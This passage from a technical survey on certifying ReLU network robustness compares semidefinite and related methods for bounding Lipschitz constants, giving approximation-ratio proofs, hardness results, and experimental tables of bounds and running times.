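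In the positive case, however, the ratio also applies to the distortion. Suppose that the rival's score minus the winner's is h(x) − m, where h has positive output weights and no biases, and the image is at zero. The largest value on a ball of radius r is rF − m, which reaches zero at r₀ = m/F, and the certified radius is within the factor c of r₀. Subtracting m invalidates the ratio for the largest output but not for the distance, because an error by some factor in F changes m/F by the same factor.

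No such guarantee is possible in general. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) define the approximation ratio of a certified radius r as r₀/r. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for perturbations measured in the 1-norm, where n is the number of neurons and o(1) vanishes as n grows. The proof is a reduction from set cover, the problem of covering a set with as few of the given subsets as possible. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also rule out algorithms that run in time 2^(o(nᶜ)) for some fixed c between 0 and 1. Froese and colleagues (2024) describe this as a hardness result for networks with an unbounded number of layers.

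For mixed output signs, the spike construction gives a stronger limit with a single hidden layer. Let the rival's score minus the winner's be the sum of the T rows of tents minus T − ½, and place the image at zero, where all tents are flat. The prediction can change only if the graph has the clique, and then it changes at a distance that grows polynomially with the size of the graph. Suppose the network also has an input y and a neuron that adds T·ReLU(y − D) to the score difference. Without a clique, the rows sum to at most T − 1, so the prediction changes only where y exceeds D. With a clique, r₀ is as small as before. Since D can be any number, even one exponentially larger than the graph, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate r₀ within any finite ratio unless P = NP, for any input norm.

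## Networks with two or more hidden layers

The semidefinite programs for the formal Lipschitz constant extend to networks of any depth and remain sound. The ratio theorems of Wang and colleagues cover only one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, the formal constant involves products of three variables, while Grothendieck's inequality applies to products of two. Applying the inequality once per layer still gives a ratio independent of the network's width, but the ratio grows quickly with depth. For the true Lipschitz constant, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a finite ratio even with only two hidden layers, unless P = NP.

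### The programs at any depth

A network with two hidden layers computes

f(x) = Σₖ uₖ ReLU( Σⱼ Vₖⱼ ReLU(wⱼ·x + βⱼ) + γₖ ),

where j runs over the n neurons of the first hidden layer, k over the m neurons of the second, and the β's and γ's are biases. LipSDP follows a change Δx of the input through both layers. In the first layer, aⱼ = wⱼ·Δx and bⱼ are again the changes in neuron j's input and output. The input to neuron k of the second layer then changes by a′ₖ = Σⱼ Vₖⱼbⱼ and its output by some b′ₖ. Each neuron still satisfies its own slope inequality, bⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) ≥ 0 or b′ₖ(a′ₖ − b′ₖ) ≥ 0, and each inequality gets one nonnegative multiplier. LipSDP-Neuron looks for multipliers λⱼ and μₖ and the smallest ρ such that

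(u·b′)² + 2 Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) + 2 Σₖ μₖb′ₖ(a′ₖ − b′ₖ) ≤ ρ|Δx|²

for all Δx, b and b′. The bound is √ρ, for the same reason as with one hidden layer.

For max-norm perturbations, Wang and colleagues keep the slope terms and change what surrounds them. They add a multiplier τᵢ ≥ 0 for each input coordinate and minimize ζ subject to

2u·b′ + 2 Σⱼ λⱼbⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) + 2 Σₖ μₖb′ₖ(a′ₖ − b′ₖ) + Σᵢ τᵢ(1 − Δxᵢ²) ≤ ζ.

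If no coordinate of Δx exceeds 1 in absolute value, all the sums are nonnegative, so the output changes by at most ζ/2. Wang and colleagues point out that building the program one inequality at a time also makes it easy to cover other architectures, such as networks with connections that skip a layer.

Each additional hidden layer adds one group of terms. The inequalities combine into a single condition on a matrix with one row for every input coordinate and every neuron, plus one for the max norm. For 784 pixels and seven hidden layers of 64 neurons, the matrix has 1,233 rows. Most of its entries are zero because each slope inequality involves only two neighbouring layers.

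The ECLipsE method uses this structure to replace the large condition with a sequence of small ones, which Kuang and colleagues derive as follows. Start with M₀, the identity matrix. For each hidden layer with weight matrix W, choose a diagonal matrix Λ of multipliers and set

M = Λ − ¼ ΛW M₋⁻¹WᵀΛ,

where M₋ is the matrix from the layer before. If M is positive definite, the change in this layer's outputs, measured by the quadratic form of M, is at most the change in the previous layer's outputs, measured by that of M₋. These inequalities link the output to the input. Any multipliers that keep every M positive definite prove a bound, but choosing them one layer at a time can give a looser bound than choosing them all together.

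Both programs bound the formal constant at every depth. The slope inequality for a neuron holds exactly when its output change is some multiple between 0 and 1 of its input change, so the constraints allow exactly the formal slopes. Slopes of 0 and 1 are still enough, since the gradient is linear in each slope when the others are fixed. The bounds can exceed the formal constant only because the programs replace numbers with vectors.

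### Products of three choices

For two hidden layers, the formal gradient is Wᵀdiag(y)Vᵀdiag(z)u, with one on-off list y for the first layer and another, z, for the second. Its 1-norm is the largest inner product with a sign vector t. Let hⱼ be the vector with entries uₖVₖⱼ, so that hⱼ·z is the slope of the output with respect to the output of first-layer neuron j. The formal constant for max-norm perturbations is then the maximum of

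Σⱼ yⱼ (wⱼ·t)(hⱼ·z)

over t, y and z. For fixed t and z, the best yⱼ is 1 when the product after it is positive and 0 otherwise, so the formal constant is the largest possible sum of the positive parts of (wⱼ·t)(hⱼ·z). Every term of the original sum contains one choice from each of t, y and z, so its degree is three. With one hidden layer it was two, which is what Grothendieck's inequality requires.

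General sums of degree three are much harder. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate the maximum of an arbitrary weighted sum of products of three signs within any constant factor. This follows from a theorem of Johan Håstad on linear equations modulo 2. An equation that fixes the parity of three bits requires a product of three signs to equal +1 or −1. Multiplying each product by its required sign and adding up gives the number of equations that hold minus the number that fail. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which almost all equations can hold at once from systems in which barely more than half can. The maximum is close to the number of equations in the first case and a tiny fraction of it in the second. Drawing the three signs from three separate lists, as t, y and z are, changes the maximum by at most a factor of 4.5 if the coefficients are symmetric.

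In 2008 Khot and Naor gave an algorithm for general forms of degree three in n signs with a ratio of order √(n/log n). They also ruled out almost polynomial ratios, under the same assumption about running times as for input norms between 1 and 2. Håstad's theorem implies that the general form has no constant-ratio algorithm if P ≠ NP, although Wang and colleagues, citing Ravindran Kannan, call the existence of one an open problem.

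The forms that networks produce have special structure. Wang and colleagues note that, for a fixed first-layer neuron j, the remaining coefficients form a rank-one matrix, the product of wⱼ and hⱼ. They had no technique for using this structure and left open whether their program has an approximation ratio independent of the network.

### Applying Grothendieck's inequality once per layer

The rank-one structure is enough to prove such a ratio. In the relaxation, each input coordinate i becomes a unit vector rᵢ, each second-layer neuron k a unit vector vₖ, and the number 1 a unit vector e. Neuron j of the first layer then has two vectors,

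Pⱼ = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢrᵢ and Qⱼ = ½ Σₖ uₖVₖⱼ(vₖ + e),

which stand for wⱼ·t and hⱼ·z. As with one hidden layer, the slope inequality confines each neuron's output vector to a ball. Choosing the best point in each ball, starting with the last layer, gives the relaxed value as the maximum of

½ Σⱼ ( Pⱼ·Qⱼ + |Pⱼ||Qⱼ| ).

When all the vectors are parallel, each term is the positive part of a product of two numbers, as in the formal constant. If every neuron has a nonzero input weight, Slater's condition holds, so this maximum equals the minimum in the program of Wang and colleagues.

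The value is at most Σⱼ |Pⱼ||Qⱼ|, and two applications of Grothendieck's inequality turn the vectors into signs.

1. Treat the lengths |Qⱼ| as fixed weights. The sum is then a form of degree two in unit vectors, so some sign vector t makes Σⱼ |wⱼ·t||Qⱼ| at least 1/K_G of it.
2. Treat the numbers |wⱼ·t| as fixed weights. Some on-off list z makes Σⱼ |wⱼ·t||hⱼ·z| at least 1/K_G of the sum from the first step.

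The last sum adds up the positive and the negative parts of the products (wⱼ·t)(hⱼ·z), so one of the two kinds contributes at least half. Replacing t by −t exchanges them. The formal constant is therefore at least 1/(2K_G²) of the program's value, and for two hidden layers and max-norm perturbations the program has approximation ratio at most

2K_G² < 6.36,

since K_G is below 1.783.

For Euclidean perturbations, the little Grothendieck inequality replaces the first step, and the ratio of LipSDP-Neuron is at most 2K_G√(π/2) ≤ 4.47.

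The argument extends to more layers by using only one consequence of each slope inequality, that a neuron's output vector is no longer than its input vector. Applying Grothendieck's inequality once replaces the vectors of the first layer with numbers and leaves a problem of the same kind with one layer fewer. The signs found this way correspond to slopes of +1 and −1, and writing each as a difference of two slopes of 0 or 1 increases the ratio by a factor of at most 2 per layer. For L hidden layers and the max norm, the ratio is at most (2K_G)^L, whatever the weights and widths. This is about 7,300 for seven hidden layers, so the guarantee has little practical value for deep networks.

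The limits from one hidden layer also apply to deeper networks, because passing a network's output through one more ReLU neuron leaves the formal constant unchanged. The maximum is reached when the new neuron is on. Under the Unique Games Conjecture, the best approximation ratio for two hidden layers and the max norm therefore lies between K_G and 2K_G².

### Why the true constant has no finite ratio

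Jordan and Dimakis proved the first strong limit on approximating the true constant. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates it within a factor of order N^(1−c) for any c > 0, where N is the length of the network's description. This holds for perturbations measured in the max norm or the 1-norm. Their proof encodes a graph's largest independent set in a network much like the one with biases in the previous section, except that each active neuron adds 1 to the norm of the gradient.

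Froese and colleagues rule out every finite factor, and need only P ≠ NP. Take a network f with one hidden layer, mixed output signs and no biases, for which deciding whether f is ever positive is NP-hard, as the previous section explained. Append one neuron to get

F(x) = ReLU(f(x)).

If f is never positive, F is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If f is positive somewhere, F is not constant, because f(0) = 0, so its Lipschitz constant is positive. A method with a finite approximation ratio must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, and so it decides whether f is ever positive. The argument works for every input norm.

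The hardness does not depend on an exact value of zero. Add a new input x₀ and consider

ReLU(M f(x)) + ReLU(x₀).

If f is never positive, the Lipschitz constant is 1. In the clique construction, if the graph has the clique, f reaches 1 at a point whose distance D from the origin is at most polynomial in the size of the graph, so the Lipschitz constant is at least M/D. Since M can be any number, the ratio between the Lipschitz constants in the two cases can be arbitrarily large.

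The formal constant does not register the difference. For ReLU(M f(x)) it is M times the formal constant of f, whether or not f is ever positive. The penalized running example from the previous section illustrates this. For f_s, the sum of the three original neurons minus s(|x₁| + |x₂|), the Euclidean constants of ReLU(f_s) are:

| Penalty s | True constant of ReLU(f_s) | Formal constant |
|---|---|---|
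| 0.99 | 0.990 | 2.380 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.394 |

At s = 0.99, f_s is positive only in two thin cones around the horizontal axis, where its gradient still has length almost 1. At s = 1 the cones disappear and the true constant drops to 0.

With one hidden layer, after merging neurons that share a hyperplane, the formal constant of a network with m neurons is at most 2m + 1 times the true one. With two or more hidden layers, no such limit exists. The two results above are therefore compatible. An efficient method can approximate the formal constant for two hidden layers within a fixed factor, but no efficient method can do so for the true constant unless P = NP. A deep network with a small semidefinite bound is insensitive, but one with a large bound may be sensitive or constant.

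### Few inputs and many layers

A low input dimension helps only when the depth is limited. A network with d inputs and ℓ hidden layers of at most n neurons has at most on the order of n^(ℓd) linear regions. For fixed ℓ and d, a computer can therefore list them all in polynomial time and find the true constant exactly. Froese and colleagues show that the exponent has to grow with d. Approximating the true constant within any factor is W[1]-hard in d for two hidden layers, and with more layers the problem is hard for higher classes of the W-hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes believed to be increasingly hard.

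The exponent also has to grow with depth. A network with one input and one hidden layer of n neurons has at most n + 1 linear pieces, but adding layers can multiply the number of pieces. On [0, 1], the function g(x) = 2 min(x, 1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and two ReLU neurons can compute it. Composing n copies of g gives a sawtooth with 2ⁿ pieces.

Li, Liu and You (2026), in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs*, use this sawtooth to encode MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-term clauses of a logical formula as possible. Each of the 2ⁿ pieces represents one assignment of truth values to the n variables. For each variable, a further composition of the same kind produces a signal that peaks exactly on the pieces where the variable is true. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates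 the Lipschitz constant of such a network within a factor below 22/21, or about 1.048. Every ReLU network can be written as the solution of a quadratic program, so the same hardness applies to the sensitivity of controllers that solve such a program at every step, even when the program has only one parameter.

Froese and colleagues prove a stronger limit: it is NP-hard to decide whether a deep ReLU network with a single input is ever positive. Applying a ReLU to the network's output gives a new network whose Lipschitz constant is zero exactly when the original is never positive or equals a positive constant everywhere. Evaluating the original at one point distinguishes these two cases. Approximating the Lipschitz constant within any finite factor is therefore NP-hard even for one input when the depth is part of the problem, so no polynomial-time relaxation can guarantee a finite ratio unless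 P = NP.

### How looseness compounds

Kuang and colleagues argue that depth also multiplies the gap between semidefinite bounds and the network's actual behavior. The gap is of order d for their networks with one hidden layer of d neurons, discussed earlier. They conclude, without a theorem, that the bounds can be exponentially loose for deeper networks.

One proof uses the tents from the discussion of mixed output signs. Let φ be the sum of k separate tents, which uses 3k neurons. Its slope is always 1, −1 or 0, and its formal constant is 2k. The value of φ always lies between 0 and 1, and φ(x) = x on that interval because the first tent rises there with slope 1. Applying φ L times therefore gives the same result as applying it once.

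Composing φ with itself L times gives a network with L hidden layers of 3k neurons each. The function is still φ, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1. In the formal gradient, the slopes can be chosen independently in each layer, and they multiply because only one number passes from each copy of φ to the next. The formal constant is therefore (2k)^L. With three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, it is 8,000, so any sound bound on it must be at least 8,000.

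The gap between the true and formal constants can grow exponentially with depth, even with two neurons per layer. The function g has slopes 2 and −2, but switching its first neuron off and its second on gives a formal slope of −4. The sawtooth formed by composing n copies of g therefore has true constant 2ⁿ and formal constant 4ⁿ.

In the tent network, a little information about the neurons' inputs would remove most of the looseness. From the second copy of φ onwards, inputs lie between 0 and 1, where only one neuron is on and the slope is 1. A method that used this fact would certify a bound of 2k instead of (2k)^L. LipSDP cannot use it because it constrains only changes in values, not the values themselves.

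### Hierarchies of tighter relaxations

A sequence of increasingly tight semidefinite programs can also bound the maximum of the polynomial in t, y and z. Jean-Bernard Lasserre introduced the standard sequence in 2001. At order r, the program replaces each product of up to 2r variables with a new variable, arranges the new variables in a matrix with one row for each product of at most r variables, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Order 1 is the ordinary relaxation with inner products. When the variables are bounded, the bounds converge to the exact maximum of the polynomial problem as r grows.

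The limit depends on how the polynomial problem describes the slopes. A linear-programming hierarchy that Fabian Latorre, Paul Rolland and Volkan Cevher proposed in 2020 allows every slope to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so for the global Lipschitz constant it cannot get below the formal constant. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, tie the slope s of each neuron to its input a with two conditions:

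s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)a ≥ 0.

The first condition forces s to be 0 or 1, and the second forces it to be 1 when a is positive and 0 when a is negative. Similar conditions describe the neurons' outputs, so the biases enter the problem and the bound can fall below the formal constant.

At a = 0 both slopes satisfy the conditions. This makes no difference for almost all weights and biases, but in a network without biases every neuron is at its threshold when x = 0. Every neuron can then take either slope, so the exact maximum over a ball around zero is again the formal constant. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) this maximum is 2, although the function equals x and has Lipschitz constant 1. Chen and colleagues prove that the maximum is always a valid Lipschitz bound, even in such cases.

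The computation grows steeply with the order, because a matrix of order r in N variables has (N + r)!/(N! r!) rows. The usual remedy splits the variables into small groups that share constraints, but each neuron's slope condition involves the whole input. For images of 784 pixels and one hidden layer, even the split version at order 2 needs a matrix with 309,291 rows for every neuron. Chen and colleagues therefore use a heuristic that treats the few constraints linking many variables more coarsely than the rest.

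One of their test networks has random banded weights, 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons. It shows what tightness costs:

| Method | Bound | Solver time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, degree 3 | 1.68 | 5 |
| Semidefinite heuristic, order 1 | 1.16 | 166 |
| Linear programs, degree 4 | 0.85 | 28,034 |
| Largest sampled slope (a lower bound) | 0.48 | |

The degree-4 linear programs ran out of memory on networks with denser weights. On a dense network with 80 inputs and one hidden layer of 80 neurons, the order-2 heuristic gave a bound of 2.68 in 10 seconds, while the degree-3 linear programs gave a looser bound of 4.68 in 71 seconds.

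Wang and colleagues object that treating the formal constant as a general polynomial problem discards what makes it tractable. General polynomial problems over a cube include finding the largest independent set in a graph, which no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate within a constant ratio unless P = NP. They also report that the linear hierarchy gives no valid bound unless its degree is at least the number of layers, counting the output layer. For a network with one hidden layer of eight neurons, they estimated that one run at degree 3 would take at least 200 hours.

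Jordan and Dimakis compute the Lipschitz constant exactly with an algorithm called LipMIP. It writes the network and its gradient as a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron has a 0-or-1 variable that indicates whether it is on. The method covers the 1-norm and the max norm on bounded input regions. Its running time is exponential in the worst case, but stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound.

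The hardness results apply to all of these methods. At any fixed order or degree, the programs of both hierarchies have polynomial size. Unless P = NP, then, for any given factor there are networks with two hidden layers on which the bound from that level exceeds the true constant by more than that factor. To guarantee a finite ratio on all such networks, the order or degree would have to grow with the network.

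## How tight the bounds are in measured networks

On trained networks small enough for an exact calculation, semidefinite bounds exceeded the formal Lipschitz constant by 5 to 6 percent for max-norm perturbations and by less than 0.1 percent for Euclidean ones. For larger networks, the bounds can only be compared with sampled gradients, and the difference includes other gaps besides the looseness of the relaxation. Newer solvers handle much larger networks and still give sound bounds, but the approximation ratio no longer holds under several of their shortcuts.

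### The 2022 experiments

Wang and colleagues implemented their programs in a tool called GeoLIP and tested it on networks that classify handwritten digits from 784 input pixels. They trained every network for ten epochs, and all reached more than 92 percent accuracy on test images. They computed bounds for one output, the score for label 8.

They compared each bound with up to four other numbers. Exhaustive search over all activation patterns gives the exact formal constant, but it was feasible only for 8 and 16 hidden neurons. The largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs is a lower bound on the true constant. LiPopt is the implementation of the linear-programming hierarchy from the previous section, and they ran it at degree 2. The last comparison is the norm product. For max-norm perturbations the results were:

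| Hidden layers × neurons | Semidefinite bound | Exact formal constant | Largest sampled gradient | LiPopt | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 8 | 142.19 | 134.76 | 134.76 | 180.38 | 411.90 |
| 1 × 16 | 185.18 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 1 × 64 | 287.60 | | 253.89 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 |
| 1 × 128 | 346.27 | | 266.22 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 |
| 1 × 256 | 425.04 | | 306.98 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |
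| 2 × 64 | 529.42 | | 311.88 | | 9,023.65 |
| 6 × 64 | 5,156.5 | | 1,168.8 | | 1.423 × 10⁷ |
| 7 × 64 | 8,327.2 | | 1,130.6 | | 8.237 × 10⁷ |

LiPopt has no entries for the deeper networks, where degree 2 gives no valid bound.

### Which ratios the theorem covers

The bound is about 1.06 times the exact formal constant with 16 hidden neurons (185.18/175.24), and also with 8. The ratio theorem for max-norm perturbations guarantees that this ratio is at most K_G. In both networks the largest sampled gradient equals the formal constant, so the true constant does too. Sampling works well at this size because 16 neurons have only 65,536 activation patterns.

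With 256 neurons, the bound is 425.04/306.98 ≈ 1.38 times the largest sampled gradient. This ratio is a product of three factors:

(bound / formal constant) × (formal constant / true constant) × (true constant / largest sampled gradient).

None of the factors can be below 1, so the bound is at most 1.38 times the formal constant of this network. Wang and colleagues note that 1.38 is below 1.783 and take this as validation of their theorem. But the theorem limits only the first factor, so the comparison does little to test the theorem, and even a ratio of 3 would not have contradicted it.

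In the Euclidean results, the semidefinite bound for 256 hidden neurons is 18.590 and the largest sampled gradient is 14.610. Their ratio is 1.272, above the proved limit of 1.253. The excess has to come from the gap between the formal and true constants or from the sampling, most likely the sampling. With fewer neurons than pixels, the weight vectors are normally linearly independent, which makes the two constants equal. And 200,000 inputs can reach at most 200,000 of about 10⁷⁷ activation patterns. The experiments did not round the semidefinite solution to an activation pattern, which would have given a lower bound on the formal constant itself.

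| Hidden neurons | Euclidean semidefinite bound | Exact formal constant | Largest sampled gradient | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.531 | 6.527 | 6.527 | 11.035 |
| 16 | 8.801 | 8.799 | 8.795 | 13.936 |
| 64 | 12.573 | | 11.901 | 22.501 |
| 128 | 15.205 | | 13.030 | 30.972 |
| 256 | 18.590 | | 14.610 | 35.716 |

For seven hidden layers, the max-norm bound is 8,327.2/1,130.6 ≈ 7.4 times the largest sampled gradient. The one-hidden-layer theorem does not cover this network, and applying Grothendieck's inequality once per layer guarantees only a factor of about 7,300. The sampled gradient gives a much stronger guarantee for this network, that the bound is at most 7.4 times both the formal and the true constant. Nobody knows how much of the 7.4 comes from the relaxation, how much from impossible activation patterns and how much from larger gradients that the sampling missed.

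The ratio grows with depth, from 1.7 for two hidden layers to 4.4 for six and 7.4 for seven, which is a factor of about 1.3 per hidden layer in each case. The norm product loses a factor of about 5 per hidden layer on the same networks. These numbers come from three networks trained in one way, so they may not carry over to others.

### Running times in 2022

Wang and colleagues report average running times per class on a workstation with 48 processors. For max-norm perturbations and 256 hidden neurons, the primal program took 70.9 seconds, the dual 976.0 seconds and LiPopt 2,690 seconds. With 16 neurons, they took 22.3, 28.1 and 1,572 seconds, while exhaustive search took 4.8 seconds. The dual program for deeper networks took 120.9 seconds with two hidden layers and 329.5 seconds with seven. The comparison between GeoLIP and LiPopt is rough because they use different solvers and programming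 languages.

For Euclidean perturbations, the difference in solving time between the two forms was larger. LipSDP, the dual form, took 758.1 seconds for 256 neurons, while the primal took 4.1 seconds and reached the same value. Solving the primal still provides a certificate, because interior-point solvers also compute a dual solution, which proves the bound after the small repair described earlier.

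Because the Euclidean program is fast, converting its bound to the max norm is more attractive than Wang and colleagues suggest. Multiplying the Euclidean bound for 256 neurons by √784 = 28 gives a max-norm bound of about 520. If the two tables describe the same networks, as they appear to, this is 22 percent above the dedicated max-norm program's bound and about half of LiPopt's.

### Solving the program for larger networks

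General-purpose solvers run out of memory on networks much smaller than those used in practice. In one experiment, LipSDP failed on a server with 528 GB of memory when the matrix had 4,021 rows. Later methods either break the large matrix condition into smaller ones or rewrite the problem for gradient-based optimization, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes a trade-off between scale and tightness.

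Some decompositions leave the bound unchanged. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that most entries of LipSDP's matrix are zero to replace the condition on that matrix with an equivalent set of smaller ones. The resulting method, Chordal-LipSDP, has a parameter that was meant to tighten the bound further, but according to *ECLipsE* the bounds are valid only at its lowest setting, zero. At that setting the value is the same as LipSDP-Neuron's, so the ratio √(π/2) for one hidden layer still holds.

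A cruder decomposition cuts a deep network into sub-networks and multiplies their bounds. Fazlyab and colleagues did this with sub-networks of five layers. The product is a valid bound, but it has the main weakness of the norm product. Rescaling a neuron at a cut can raise one sub-network's bound without lowering the next one's, so the product can grow without limit while the function stays the same.

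### Stopping the dual early

LipDiff, introduced by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, replaces the matrix constraint in LipSDP with a penalty in the objective. The penalty is a fixed number times the largest eigenvalue of the constraint matrix, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. For one hidden layer, the fixed number is 2 plus the sum of the squared lengths of the weight vectors. It is an upper bound on the trace of the primal solutions after some redundant constraints are added, and it plays the same role as the number of rows N in the 2018 training objective of Raghunathan and colleagues.

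The penalized problem has the same optimum as LipSDP. Every choice of its variables gives a valid bound, so gradient descent can stop at any time. LipDiff estimates the largest eigenvalue with the Lanczos method, which approaches it from below, so a certificate requires an accurate eigenvalue at the end.

LipDiff's starting bound equals the norm product, and optimization improves on it. Running it to the optimum keeps the approximation ratio of √(π/2) for one hidden layer. If it stops early, its bound is only guaranteed in general to be no worse than the norm product, which has no finite approximation ratio.

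How much an early stop costs depends on the network:

| Network | Norm product | LipSDP | LipDiff | LipDiff with exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 s) | 4.90 (29 s) | 4.86 (19 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 (179 s) | 13.08 (559 s) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, convolutional | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (2,777 s) | 18.52 (stopped at 10 hours) |

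The first network has 256 hidden neurons, judging by its 203,530 parameters, although the text gives 128. LipDiff's bound for this network is 1.7 percent above the optimum, so it is at most 1.27 times the formal constant. For the convolutional network on digits, the run with exact eigenvalues shows that the faster run stopped at least 13 percent above the optimum. For CIFAR-10, the matrix has 22,529 rows, and the table does not show how far the bound of 14.82 is from the optimum.

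LipDiff's bound depends heavily on its starting point. From a random start, LipDiff returned 2,201.66 for the convolutional digit network, 89 times the norm product. *ECLipsE* also reports LipDiff values 10 to 100 times the norm product on moderately deep random networks, and up to a million times on networks with 50 layers. A run from the intended starting point should never exceed the norm product if it keeps its best value, so these results seem more likely to come from random starts or numerical trouble than from a limit of the method.

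Wang and colleagues (2024) also applied LipDiff to AlexNet, an image classifier much larger than the networks above. They had to split it into sub-networks, and the resulting bound was 73 percent below the norm product.

### Choosing multipliers one layer at a time

The recursion behind ECLipsE, described in the previous section, turns LipSDP's large condition into one small condition per layer without any loss. The loss comes from how the method picks the multipliers. After finishing one layer, ECLipsE chooses the next layer's multipliers Λ to make c as large as possible subject to

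M − c VᵀV being positive semidefinite,

where M is the matrix that the recursion computes from Λ and V is the weight matrix that follows. It then fixes Λ and moves on.

With one hidden layer, ECLipsE fixes nothing too early. V is the row of output weights, and eliminating Δx from LipSDP's condition gives exactly this small program, with c = 1/ρ. ECLipsE therefore gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron and keeps the ratio √(π/2).

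With two hidden layers, it can overestimate the Lipschitz constant by any factor. Suppose a network computes ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x), where w₁ and w₂ are unit vectors at 60 degrees to each other. Its second hidden layer multiplies the first value by D and leaves the second unchanged, and the output layer multiplies the first value by 1/D. The Lipschitz constant is √3 ≈ 1.73 for every D. LipSDP-Neuron also gives √3, because rescaling does not affect it and the norm product for D = 1 is √3.

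ECLipsE's program for the first hidden layer minimizes the largest eigenvalue of VM⁻¹Vᵀ, where V has the entries D and 1 on its diagonal. For large D, this eigenvalue depends almost entirely on the first neuron. Increasing the second neuron's multiplier would slightly worsen the first neuron's contribution, so the optimal value of that multiplier is about 2/D². The final bound is then at least about D/√2, or about 70 for D = 100. Rescaling the neurons before running the method would fix this example.

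*ECLipsE* reports that choosing multipliers in sequence causes only a minor loss of tightness, and its experiments support this. On digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 to 400 neurons, its estimates were very similar to LipSDP's wherever LipSDP finished within 30 minutes. ECLipsE is much faster on deep networks. For n hidden layers of m neurons, the computation is of order n⁴m⁴ for LipSDP and nm⁴ for ECLipsE. With 80 neurons per layer, LipSDP-Neuron did not finish within 15 minutes at 30 layers, while ECLipsE's time grew only linearly with depth. Wide layers remain a problem for ECLipsE, which at 50 layers did not finish within 30 minutes once each layer had 300 neurons.

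A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and computes it with a formula instead of a semidefinite program. If σ is the largest eigenvalue of WM₋⁻¹Wᵀ, the multiplier is 2/σ. ECLipsE-Fast computed a bound for a network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons in 15.63 seconds. But with L hidden layers, its bound is never less than the norm product divided by 2^(L/2), because the eigenvalues of the new M⁻¹ always lie between σ/2 and σ, and setting them all to σ at every layer would give the norm product. In the running example, the bound is 1.5, the norm product of 2.121 divided by √2, while LipSDP gives 1.061. Since the norm product has no finite approximation ratio, ECLipsE-Fast has none either.

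| Method | Large case tested | Ratio √(π/2) for one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Chordal-LipSDP, parameter zero | networks of growing depth | kept |
| LipDiff, run to the optimum | 1,041 matrix rows | kept |
| LipDiff, stopped early | 22,529 matrix rows | lost |
| ECLipsE | 100 layers of 80 neurons | kept, but no ratio for two or more |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 50 layers of 1,000 neurons | lost |

More recent work has moved towards bounds that depend on the input region. In 2026 Xu and Sivaranjani, who developed ECLipsE, followed it with ECLipsE-Gen-Local, which bounds local Lipschitz constants. Kuang and colleagues cite it as an up-to-date survey of the problem. A local bound can be smaller than the global formal constant, so the ratio theorems do not apply to it. Kuang and colleagues also mention an October 2026 method by Biertümpfel, Hu and Seiler that uses a semidefinite program inside an exponential-time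 search to tighten the bound.

### How much of the gain is rescaling

In the rescaling experiment mentioned in the first section, Kuang and colleagues used a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs. In the Euclidean norm, rescaling lowered the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, and the semidefinite method, ECLipsE, gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds.

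They conclude that rescaling accounts for more than half of the semidefinite method's advantage, since it removes 4.84 of the 8.90 units between the first number and the last. The two steps enlarge the certified radius by a similar proportion, 22 percent for rescaling and a further 23 percent for ECLipsE. LipSDP might have gained more, but they did not run it. They report that the difference between the two methods nearly disappears for networks trained with an adaptive optimizer.

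LipSDP's multipliers explain why rescaling tightens the norm product so much. If we replace LipSDP's slope condition with bᵢ² ≤ aᵢ², which allows slopes between −1 and 1, the large matrix condition separates into one condition per layer. At any depth, the optimal value is then exactly the norm product under the best rescaling, and the multipliers are the squared scaling factors. LipSDP's original condition adds only the constraint that ReLU's slopes are never negative.

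For one hidden layer and one output, the semidefinite bound S improves on the best rescaled norm product R by at most a factor of 2. R is the largest Frobenius norm of the matrix P = Σuᵢwᵢvᵢᵀ over unit vectors vᵢ, while S uses (vᵢ + v₀)/2 in place of vᵢ, where v₀ is also a unit vector. These averages have length at most 1, so S ≤ R. To show that S ≥ R/2, take the vᵢ that attain R and let Q = Σuᵢwᵢv₀ᵀ. The squared norms of P + Q and P − Q average at least R², so one of these matrices has norm at least R. Half of that norm is at most S, since P − Q is P + Q with v₀ replaced by −v₀.

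Combining this with the ratio theorem gives

R ≤ 2S ≤ 2√(π/2) × formal constant ≈ 2.51 × formal constant.

The best rescaled norm product therefore has a finite approximation ratio, unlike the plain norm product. In the running example, R = 2.121 and S = 1.061, so R/S attains the factor of 2.

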